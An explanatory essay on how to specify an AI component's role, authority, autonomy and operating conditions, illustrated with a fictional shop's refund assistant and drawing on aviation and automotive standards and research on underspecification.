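# How to specify and bound the role of AI components in deployed systems

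## What an AI component is, and why its job is hard to write down

An AI component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It may be the software that recognises pedestrians for a car, grades photographs of the retina in a clinic, or reads complaints to an online shop and decides what to do about them. The component works alongside ordinary programs, stored data, company rules and people, and the public encounters them all as a single product. Before that product is released, somebody has to judge whether its makers can define, limit and supervise the component's job well enough.

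Engineers have long judged valves, autopilots and payroll programs by writing down what each must do, then checking it against that statement. A trained model comes with no such statement, which causes most of the difficulty in deploying one.

### The refund assistant

A fictional online shop that lets an AI assistant handle refunds will serve as an example. All of its numbers are invented. An assistant is a system that a person addresses in ordinary language and that answers or acts for that person.

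The shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month from customers who say, for example, that a kettle arrived cracked or a jacket never came. Of these, 500 exceed $200 and go to a person. The assistant decides the other 9,500 alone and gets 2% of them, or 190, wrong. Each error costs the shop $50 on average, for a total of $9,500 a month, or $1 per request the assistant decides. Two reviewers can together check 2,000 requests a month, a fifth of all those received.

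### Model, component and system

The model inside the refund assistant is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. On its own, it is a file of numbers and instructions for combining them, so it has no access to the shop's orders and cannot issue payments. The component is the model together with the code that prepares its input and processes its output. In the refund assistant, this code combines the customer's message with the order record and converts the model's reply into "approve" or "refuse". The system is the component plus the order database, the payment software, the $200 rule and the two reviewers.

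Aviation engineers make the same distinctions. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues place a "machine learning constituent" between the model and the aircraft's subsystems. This constituent groups one or more models with their pre- and post-processing, and is the smallest unit to which a systems engineer can assign a function.

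Usage is looser elsewhere. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. European law draws a similar distinction. On its help pages for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission cites a recital under which models are essential components of AI systems but need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems.

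The boundary between a model and the system built around it has mattered in practice. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over its obscene output. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce that output. Italy's data protection authority had the reverse problem with ChatGPT in 2023, when it objected to the personal data used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where no change to the service would remove it.

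A reported result belongs to the whole system that was measured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines that system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness (prompts, memory, tools, checks, rules for retrying), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing the commands that the model can reach may alter the outcome even if the model's parameters stay the same. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) call the job that a language model does in a system its functional role, and they also warn that a system's results reflect its other components. The refund assistant's 2% therefore applies to only one configuration, and the shop has to measure again if it rewrites the prompt or changes the layout of its order records.

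### Who chooses the next step

Systems built on the same model can differ in whether code or the model directs the work. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents, and many developers now use this distinction. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of steps and the model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and the tools it uses.

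The refund assistant is a workflow, so its code sets the order of the steps. The code reads the amount and sends any request above $200 to a reviewer. For the rest, it fetches the order, uses the model to decide whether to approve the refund, and passes any approval to the payment software. An agent for the same shop would have a goal and a set of tools, and it would choose its own steps. It might look up the courier's tracking record, ask for a photograph, search the customer's earlier complaints and then issue the refund. It might also take only some of these steps, in a different order, or stop and ask a member of staff.

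Real designs can be part workflow and part agent. Anthropic uses the term "workflow" for a design in which one model splits a task into subtasks, hands them to other models and combines the results, even though nobody has fixed the subtasks beforehand. If the test is what chooses the next step, this design is a mixture, because the code sets the order of splitting and combining while the model chooses the subtasks. EU law does not settle the classification, since the European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and applies the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models to agents as well.

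For someone who has to write the job down, the distinction has a plain consequence. A designer can list every path through a workflow by reading its code, and only the content of the model's steps remains open. With an agent the paths are open as well. (Which design a product should use depends on what the extra freedom is worth.)

### A specification made of examples

Suppose the shop also has a written rule to refund any unopened item returned within 30 days. A programmer can turn that into a few lines of code. A tester can try returns on day 30 and day 31, and read the line that compares the dates. If the program pays a refund on day 31, nobody will dispute that it is wrong, because the rule is on paper.

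Now suppose the shop must decide whether a customer's account of a cracked kettle is believable. No one at the shop can write out a rule for this, which is why the shop wants a model. The designers collect past requests with the right decisions attached, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit those decisions. The designers don't state what the model should do with any other request, so that has to be inferred from the data.

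The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's training examples as its specification, in place of the written functional specification an ordinary component has. Since no one can collect an example of every possible input, that specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get a response between their correct answers. This assumption can fail. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, turned out to rely on snow in the background. Training also tends to lower the overall error rate by improving accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones, which is a problem wherever the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

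Mathematical proof is the strongest tool for checking ordinary software, but it does not work well for AI components. To prove that a vision component recognises cars, an engineer would first have to define exactly what it is for an image to contain a car, and it is unclear how to do that. Existing methods can certify robustness to some narrowly defined disturbances, but they do not scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing instead. Tests are valid only if the data vary in all the ways that will matter after deployment, and no one can confirm that beforehand.

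Written specifications also have gaps, and ordinary programs misbehave in cases that nobody thought of. But an engineer can find the line of code that determines what the program does in such a case and change it, whereas a gap in an AI component's training data leaves no such line to read.

The difficulty is less visible with language models, because developers steer them with a prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that looks much like a specification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this resemblance in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated some requirements and omitted others, and measured how often the outputs met each one. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under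 some condition, such as a warning about the weather, the share was 22.9%.

The models' handling of unstated requirements was also less stable. When a developer moved to a newer version of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Putting every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones in the study inferred more, so current models are probably better at inferring unstated requirements. The finding about updates is harder to dismiss, since a shop that rents its model from a supplier may not control when the model changes.

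### Equal scores, different behaviour

An incomplete specification matters more because the models that satisfy it do not all behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this point widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source.

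In one of their cases, they took a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and trained its last stage ten times, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values. They then compared the calibration of two of the ten models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients it assigns a 70% risk have the disease. On photographs from the four camera types in the training data, the two models were nearly indistinguishable, but on a fifth type that was not in the training data, their calibration differed. A clinic that looked only at the standard test would have had no reason to prefer either model and might have installed the worse one.

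The retinal evidence is modest because only 287 photographs came from the fifth camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. A larger experiment in the same paper gave a similar result. Fifty image classifiers, again differing only in the seed, averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's standard test score was at best a weak predictor of how well it would do.

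A toy model of an epidemic shows where the freedom comes from. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts settle that difference and nothing else. Say the counts show growth of 0.25 a day. An infectious period of 4 days with β = 0.5 fits them, and so does one of 20 days with β = 0.3. Run forward, the short infection peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, the long one with about 53%. (These values are only an illustration; the pair of forecasts that D'Amour and colleagues plotted had peaks orders of magnitude apart.) More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between them. Knowing from patients how long the infection lasts would.

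The new camera explains why the retinal models' performance could suffer, but not why models from an identical process should suffer differently. The remedy depends on what is wrong with the training data. If the data are misleading, every model trained on them will learn the same error. If they only leave some behaviour undetermined, a good model may already be among the candidates, and a test of that behaviour can identify it. Designers therefore have to name the behaviours they need and test for each, because the average score does not show whether a model has them.

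Researchers still study the effect, often under the name predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept, and who may fairly ask why the bank used the model it did. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that two models can give the same answer by relying on different features, so their agreement on one case is weak evidence that they will agree on the next. The seed also affects language models. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model given further training on the same data with the same settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on a measure of harmful output, depending on the seed.

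The refund shop faces the same risk. Suppose it tests two versions of its component and both get 2% of last year's requests wrong. In spring it starts selling furniture, and customers write about scratched table legs and missing screws. The shop can't tell from the identical scores which version will keep working.

### What the designer has to settle

Neither the training data nor the prompt fully defines the component's job, so the people who deploy it have to finish defining it. They have to decide whether it grants refunds or only recommends them. They also need to state the conditions under which the 2% holds, including whether it covers furniture, gifts and messages in a second language, and what evidence supports that figure. If the component has a $200 limit, they have to decide whether to enforce it in the payment software or only state it in the prompt. They need a plan for monitoring,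 since two reviewers can check 2,000 cases and 10,000 arrive. Finally, they have to decide who is responsible when the assistant refuses an honest customer.

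## The role: what the component contributes and what it may decide

A component's role consists of what it contributes, how far the system relies on that contribution, and what the component may do without approval. Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A model that recommends refunds and a model that pays them may make the same judgement, but the shop relies less on the first because a reviewer can reject its bad recommendations. Two models that both pay refunds without review still have different roles if one may pay up to $200 and the other up to $2,000.

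How much a system relies on a model can determine whether the model helps at all. Samani and Atkeson describe COCO-TAMP, a system that uses a language model's knowledge of where people keep household objects to guide a robot's search. It treats that knowledge as one input to a statistical estimate, which a fixed formula updates as the robot looks around. In simulation, this cut average planning and execution time by 62.7% compared with a baseline without the model's knowledge. When a variant asked the model to update the estimates directly, the robot failed in three of five simulated trials, while the variants that used the formula completed the tasks. Five trials is a small sample.

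### Capability, authority and autonomy

A component's capability is what it can do, its authority is what its owners permit it to do, and its autonomy is what it does without a person taking part. The refund assistant's model could produce a verdict on a $900 claim as easily as on a $40 one, so it has the capability for both. It has no authority over the $900 claim, which goes to a reviewer. It has authority over the $40 claim and considerable autonomy, because nobody approves its decision before the refund is paid.

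The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to deploying agents written with the consultancy Capgemini, reports that companies can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do but often have no consistent way to settle what it may do in a given workflow. This claim reflects practitioners' impressions, gathered in workshops and interviews, rather than measurement. The guide defines authority as an agent's permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact, including permission to make commitments that bind the organisation. A refund is one such commitment. According to the guide, an agent that hands work to another cannot pass on authority it does not hold. If the shop's assistant called on a second agent to settle a $900 claim, that agent would have no more right to pay it than the assistant has.

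An agent's authority (what it is permitted to do) and its autonomy (how far it acts without human involvement) can vary independently. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* that an agent may have permission for many actions and still need a person's approval for each. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe the opposite case in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where an agent's only tool is a calculator but it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

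Autonomy also has two parts, who starts the work and who approves it, and a role has to cover both. AWS separates them with the example of a calendar assistant. The simplest version looks up free times, and the user books the meeting. A more capable version proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees. With more autonomy, the assistant books the best slot without approval, though a user still has to ask for the meeting. The most autonomous version reads the summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed to a session on Friday, and books them a time without being asked. The refund assistant pays without approval but never opens a case, because a customer has to write first.

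Authors use these terms differently, which makes the distinctions easy to lose. AWS uses "agency" for the actions an agent has permission to take. Feng and colleagues use it for the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which is smaller if the agent has few tools. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, which most writers on agents would call autonomy.

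### Eight functional roles

Samani and Atkeson found language models doing eight kinds of job in the systems they reviewed, many of which were in robotics and materials research. The right-hand column below gives a possible example of each job in the shop.

| Functional role | What the model contributes | Example from the review | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulator or architect | An objective, a specification or code | Writes the reward functions from which a robot learns | Drafts the refund rules |
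| Candidate proposer | A possible design or solution | Proposes sequences of monomers, the building blocks of polymers | Suggests a repair, a replacement or a refund |
| Search shaper | Guidance on where to look | Steers a search for good 3D-printing settings | Suggests which past complaints a reviewer should read first |
| Consequence modeler | A prediction made before anyone measures the outcome | Predicts how well a polymer film will conduct electricity | Predicts whether a refused customer will dispute the charge |
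| Evaluator | A score, verdict or critique | Judges whether a plan for rearranging blocks is valid | Judges whether a customer's account is believable |
| Selector or planner | A choice of action, tool or plan | Generates the plan for rearranging the blocks | Chooses between "approve" and "refuse" |
| Coordinator | The routing or combining of other contributions | Merges several models' answers into one | Sends each claim to a suitable reviewer |
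| Controller | A physical action or low-level command | Proposes velocity commands for a mobile robot | No close counterpart |

The refund model fills two of these roles. It evaluates the customer's story and then selects an action, but the shop sees only the action. If the shop logged the evaluation separately, it could tell whether a wrong action came from misjudging the story or from choosing badly after judging the story correctly.

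The order of the list, from writing objectives to moving a robot, does not rank the roles by danger. A controller acts on the world directly, but a single command may move the robot only a few centimetres. A formulator moves no money itself, but if the shop adopts a bad refund rule it drafted, the mistake repeats in every case to which the rule applies. The shop does have time to test a draft rule on last year's requests before adopting it, whereas a controller's command can be checked only in the moment before it is executed.

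Samani and Atkeson's role names are most useful when one model does several jobs in the same system. In a 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks, and in another setup it also judged whether such plans were valid. Producing a bad plan and misjudging a plan are different failures, so each role needs its own measurement.

### Relying on a model less

Samani and Atkeson also list six ways in which a system can change its reliance on a model. Each requires something besides the model.

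*Assignment* determines whether the model or another source supplies a contribution, so it requires another source. The shop already uses assignment when its code sends claims above $200 to a reviewer. *Influence* is how much weight the model's contribution gets relative to other information. The shop could weigh the model's assessment of a missing-parcel claim against the courier's delivery record, if it has that record. *Invocation* determines when the system calls the model for new output, and it requires a way to proceed without that output. For unopened items, the shop's 30-day rule provides one.

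*Oversight* means deciding whether to check a contribution before using it. The system can check only if it has a means of doing so. *Persistence* concerns whether the system keeps a contribution already in use, which it can drop if it has some way to continue without it. A robot can abandon a plan after the first few steps. A shop that pays at once can no longer drop an approval, but if its payment software waited a day, the shop could cancel the approval when the courier reported overnight that the parcel had arrived. *Latitude* is the range of options from which the model may choose. Narrowing it requires a mechanism that works independently of the model, such as payment software that rejects any amount above $200.

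In every case, the system relies less on the model by relying more on something else, such as reviewers, courier records or written rules. Without any of these, the shop could only stop using the model. These substitutes are also limited. After dealing with the large claims, the shop's two reviewers have time each month for 1,500 of the 9,500 requests that the assistant decides alone. The shop needs a substitute other than reviewers' time for the remaining 8,000.

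A second language model can be an unreliable check. In the blocks study, GPT-4 as judge accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. Current models may well judge better, but a model may share the errors of the model it checks. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same objective, and no reweighting of their predictions could have removed the error. A check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the model's, which is a reason to prefer a courier's record to a second model's reading of the customer's message.

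Adjusting how much a system relies on an AI component can help when a good substitute exists. CALIPER, a program that searches for designs meeting several goals at once, tests a language model's prior expectations against measurements before deciding whether to use them. It matched a version that always used the expectations when they helped, and did better than that version when they hurt. Samani and Atkeson themselves call the work on adapting reliance emerging and limited. Most of their examples come from simulated robots and design searches, where the system soon gets feedback on whether a suggestion was good, whereas the shop may never find out whether the kettle was cracked.

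Aviation regulators already tie the amount of proof they ask for to how much people rely on a tool. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but would need it if unverified outputs went into safety-related work. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that people rely on less. Its language model drafts accounts of how hazards might combine, and safety analysts review, classify and accept each one before it enters any document that matters for certification. If the model wrote directly into those documents without that review, it would have a different role, even if its text were identical.

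### Scales of automation

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines had the advantage in speed, force, repetition, computation and doing many things at once. Such a list helps a designer allot tasks, but it becomes outdated as machines improve, and machines have been able to perceive patterns for some time. It also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, which leaves no place for a machine that recommends and a person who decides.

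Later scales divided that middle ground into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. One system might gather and analyse data by itself but leave the decision and the action to a person, while another waits for a person's decision and then carries it out automatically.

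EASA based its levels for machine learning on those four functions. At Level 1 the software informs the person (1A) or supports a choice between options (1B), and the person decides. At Level 2 the system can decide and act, but the person can intervene in every action. At Level 2A, for example, a pilot may abort a landing that the system has decided to continue. At Level 2B the system holds part of the authority, as with a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot and redivides them during the flight. At Level 3A a person can override the system only when safety requires it. For example, an operator watching a fleet of drones may end one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B no person is involved in the operation.

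These levels are still changing. The 2024 concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed new issue, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes this issue as extending the guidance to Level 3, and EASA's September conference paper still called it proposed. The conference paper also includes a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Separately, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

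Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate each role with the same agent, model and tools handling a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summaries on request. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and drafts but may have no way to edit them directly. An approver is needed only when the agent meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or a step important enough to require consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

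Because the agent's abilities stay the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The argument works for reducing autonomy, since a developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask. But their proposed test of an agent's autonomy level partly measures capability. The tester starts with no user involvement and adds more until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would miss that rate at the top level, so the tester would try it at lower levels, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for anyone.

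The names of levels can mislead, because one scale may use a word for the AI's role and another may use it for the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that grades the AI's role. Its second level is "AI as a consultant", in which the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

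### Whether one level is enough

Suppose the shop also had its model write a recommendation for each of the 500 claims above $200, and a reviewer read the recommendation and decided the claim. The assistant would then advise on large claims and act on small ones.

If we treat the shop's reviewer as the pilot, EASA's scale puts the large claims at Level 1B and the small ones at Level 3B, because nobody is involved in the small ones before payment. EASA gives a mixed system the highest level it reaches and keeps that level fixed in operation, so the whole assistant is 3B. That is a sensible way to decide how much evidence the shop should collect, since no reviewer will catch mistakes in the unsupervised decisions. But the label describes the role poorly, because a new employee who read "3B" would expect the assistant to pay a $900 claim without review.

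Feng and colleagues' scale is also hard to apply here because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, but the person who could stop a payment works for the shop. A scale based on the user's involvement has no obvious place for a reviewer who never made the request. Their proposed certificates, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, would also reduce a mixed role to a single level, as EASA's rule does.

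The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens do better, provided the shop fills them in separately for each kind of claim.

| Function | Claims up to $200 | Claims above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Code fetches the order | Code fetches the order |
| Analysing | Model weighs the customer's account | Model weighs the customer's account |
| Deciding | Model | Reviewer, with the model's recommendation |
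| Acting | Payment software pays at once | Payment software pays after the reviewer approves |

EASA warns applicants against splitting a system into very small functions, because some of them will be ones that no person was ever meant to oversee, and these raise the level. For the shop, a new column is worth adding wherever a person's part changes, which happens only at $200.

Neither a level nor this table shows how much is at stake. The assistant would stay at 3B even if the shop raised its limit to $2,000. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can generate revenue poses much the same risks as one that needs none, though the two sit at different levels. The specification therefore has to state the amounts, the permitted actions and the exceptions in words.

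### The refund assistant's role statement

A first attempt might read as follows.

> The assistant helps customers with refunds.

Nothing the assistant could do would clearly breach this role description. A $5,000 payment helps the customer, and so does a voucher the shop never meant to offer. If the assistant refused an honest customer's claim, the customer might say it had not helped, but the shop could answer that the assistant had dealt with the request.

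The World Economic Forum recommends that a role definition include the agent's purpose, the tasks inside and outside its scope, the actions it may take freely, under conditions, or not at all, and named owners. The shop decides not to add the recommendations on large claims, so the statement could read like this.

> The component reads a customer's refund request and the matching order record, and returns either "approve" or "refuse". It alone decides requests of up to $200, including anything the shop has already refunded on the same order, and nobody checks these decisions before they take effect. A reviewer decides all requests above that limit, without a recommendation from the component. The component may approve a refund only if the order exists and the refund is no larger than the price the customer paid. The money returns to the card or account that paid for the order. The component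 may not start a refund that no customer has requested, change an order record, offer a voucher or other compensation, or reopen a request that a reviewer has refused. Only the head of customer service, who owns this statement, may raise the limit or add to the permitted actions.

Most of these sentences concern something that leaves a record. An employee with access to the payments and the order database could look for a refund above $200, a refund larger than the price, or money sent to a different card, without having to judge whether any kettle was cracked.

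The statement also distinguishes a breach from an error. If the assistant pays $60 for a kettle that was never damaged, it has made one of its 190 monthly errors but stayed within its role. If it pays $240 to a customer whose jacket did go missing, the decision is correct but still a breach. A shop that counted only wrong decisions would miss the second case, and the next such payment might go to someone making a false claim.

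Writing the limit down exactly reveals a gap in the software. The shop's code checks the amount of each request separately, so a customer can get around the $200 rule by splitting a $350 claim into two of $175. The second payment is a breach under the full statement of the limit, though not under the vague one. Anyone can find the breach in the records, but only after the payment has been made.

The shop may also want to set different limits on refusals and payouts. The World Economic Forum advises stricter limits on irreversible actions. A reviewer can overturn a refusal when the customer complains, but money is hard to recover once the shop has paid it out. The statement gives the component the same authority over both, which the shop might defend because $200 is a small loss. That would be harder to defend for a $900 sofa, and the statement does not yet specify whether the component may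 decide furniture claims.

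## Purpose and operating conditions: where the role holds

The refund assistant's role statement leaves out furniture because the shop sold none when it measured the 2% error rate. Suppose that in April 600 of the 9,500 requests the assistant decides are about furniture, and that it gets 60 of them wrong. If it still gets 2% of the other 8,900 wrong, or 178, its overall error rate is 2.5%. A manager who watches only the average might attribute the increase to a bad month and miss the 10% error rate on furniture.

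A specification has to state the component's operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and surroundings for which its owners have tested and approved the role.

### The operational design domain

The car industry calls such conditions the operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system, or a single feature of one, is designed to work. They can include weather, place, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The 2021 edition was still current in March 2026.

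Briefly leaving the operating domain does not always matter. The standard describes a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature steers by its digital map and the car in front until they reappear. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. The driving system has to determine when a lapse is serious enough to need a fallback, because the requirement for visible lane lines does not specify this.

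ISO's standard for writing these domains, *Road Vehicles*, arranges the conditions in a hierarchy. Vehicles at every level of automation need a list of conditions except those at Level 5, the highest, whose domain the standard treats as unlimited because they could drive anywhere.

### Purpose, conditions, surroundings and data

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. The refund assistant's purpose is to decide refund requests from the shop's customers. Its operating conditions are narrower because they exclude requests that fit this purpose but that nobody has tested the assistant on. If the shop advertised "instant refunds on everything we sell", it would widen the purpose to include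 furniture without having tested the assistant on furniture refunds.

Customers will send messages in Spanish, claims for gifts with no order record and forwarded letters from solicitors, whether or not the operating conditions allow for them.

The data do not define the conditions either. If last year's requests run only to October, they include none about Christmas gifts, even if the shop means the assistant to work in December. They may also include refunds under a returns policy that the shop has since dropped, and the conditions should exclude those.

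### From the system down to the component's inputs

A designer can begin with the whole system and work down to the component. EASA's guidance expects this in aviation but prescribes no method, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one. Developers first write a concept of operations, which identifies the users, describes what the system can and cannot do, and works through scenarios, including some in which the system is outside its conditions. They then write the system's operating conditions as statements that each include or exclude something. Next they split the system into functions and work out which of these the learned component performs. Only then do they write the component's own conditions, as ranges and distributions of the values it receives. (EASA uses "operational design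 domain" for the component's conditions and "operational domain" for the system's, whereas carmakers use "operational design domain" for the system.)

Operating conditions described in general terms for the whole system have to be restated as measurable quantities for the AI component. For a system that helps pilots avoid collisions, "another aircraft is close" has to become a relative height in feet and a number of seconds until the closest approach. Developers need this precision because they use the component's conditions to decide what data to collect and to check that the data cover those conditions.

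Separate ranges for each value are not enough, because the values depend on one another. A suitable landing speed depends on the weather, and a normal height and a normal speed may be impossible or unsafe in combination. Werner and colleagues applied their method to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables of advice. They got a more detailed set of conditions than others had produced for the same task, but this is a modest result because a detailed list can still omit the one attribute that matters for safety.

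### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know how the values depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, for deriving the conditions from records instead.

1. Engineers collect records of operating states, each a set of numbers such as height and speed, and label each record as inside or outside the intended conditions. They set some of the inside records aside for choosing a threshold at the end.
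2. They merge records that lie closer together than their instruments can resolve. Otherwise a state that someone happened to record a hundred times would count as a hundred pieces of evidence.
3. Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor with an affinity around it, a score that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter, the affinity at distance d is exp(−d²/2w²), where w is the width of the anchor's influence.
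4. The program sets each width from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Anchors in crowded regions get wide influence, so that the gaps between them close, and isolated anchors get much less.
5. The program combines the affinities of all N anchors into one score for any state x:

   α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A state one width from one anchor and two widths from another has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14, and a combined score of about 0.66.
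6. The program computes the score at every outside record. If any score exceeds the engineers' chosen maximum, such as 0.01, the program narrows the anchor that contributes most to it, and repeats this until no score exceeds the maximum.
7. The engineers decide what share of valid cases they can accept rejecting, and use the records set aside in step 1 to set the threshold. With 99 such records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among them. A new valid case of the same kind then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below it.

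In use, a state counts as inside if its score reaches the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on the vertical part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In one test, they marked off a dangerous region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from the dangerous region. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% when it had only inside records, and 0.55% when it also had outside records from the region.

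The method also rejects many valid states. With all 622,110 anchors and a 10% limit on rejected valid cases, more than 99% of the test states it accepted belonged to the known domain, but it rejected 41% of the test states that belonged. The rejection rate exceeded 10% because the limit applies to new cases that resemble the recorded ones, and the records don't cover large parts of the domain. The method would reject far fewer than 41% of valid states for an operator whose flights resembled the records.

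A more basic limit is that the method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If pilots often fly a risky manoeuvre, the method will place it inside the domain unless someone labels it as outside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety argument. They have not tested the method when conditions in service drift away from the records or when some labels are wrong.

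### Words and arrays of numbers

Safety standards increasingly call for a precise description of the operating domain, but some safety engineers think this effort is partly misplaced. The position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, SAFECOMP 2024) argues that people describe a domain in terms such as road layout, weather and other road users, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. An input may therefore fit the description and still be unlike anything the network can handle. The paper shows a photograph of a building with street art on it, which an image-recognition model labelled a bus. It also cites the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

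People may also list conditions as limits because they are hard for people, even if they are not hard for the network. Fog, for example, is hard for people to see through, but it will not necessarily be hard for the network in the same way. Ryan and McDermid expect that adding more detail to the description, or more unusual cases to the tests, would at best close a few gaps and might give engineers false confidence.

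Their paper has no experiment, but D'Amour and colleagues measured the same problem in retinal models they trained. A photograph from the fifth camera fits the description "a photograph of the retina" as well as any other, yet the models' calibration differed on such photographs.

A domain derived from data avoids part of the objection because it consists of numbers from the start. It works best in cases like collision avoidance, where the network's inputs are the same values that describe the situation. A camera image has far too many values for this approach. Engineers would have to either summarise the image by weather and light, which means describing the domain in words again, or measure the distance between arrays of pixels, which may be large even when the same street has only shifted slightly to the left. Christensen and colleagues had trouble with as few as five parameters. With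 the threshold fixed at 0.5, their method accepted 86% of the test points outside a five-dimensional domain. Setting the threshold from held-out records is therefore essential. When they did this, the method accepted at most 6.4% of outside points in any of their tests.

Ryan and McDermid want to know where the model works, which even a perfect map of the data would not fully show, since the retinal models differed despite having the same training data. They propose designing the component from the human description, then probing the finished model to find where it actually fails. Engineers would retrain it only if a gap were dangerous and nothing else in the system could cover it, because retraining may open gaps elsewhere. Ryan and McDermid admit that they do not know how feasible this is.

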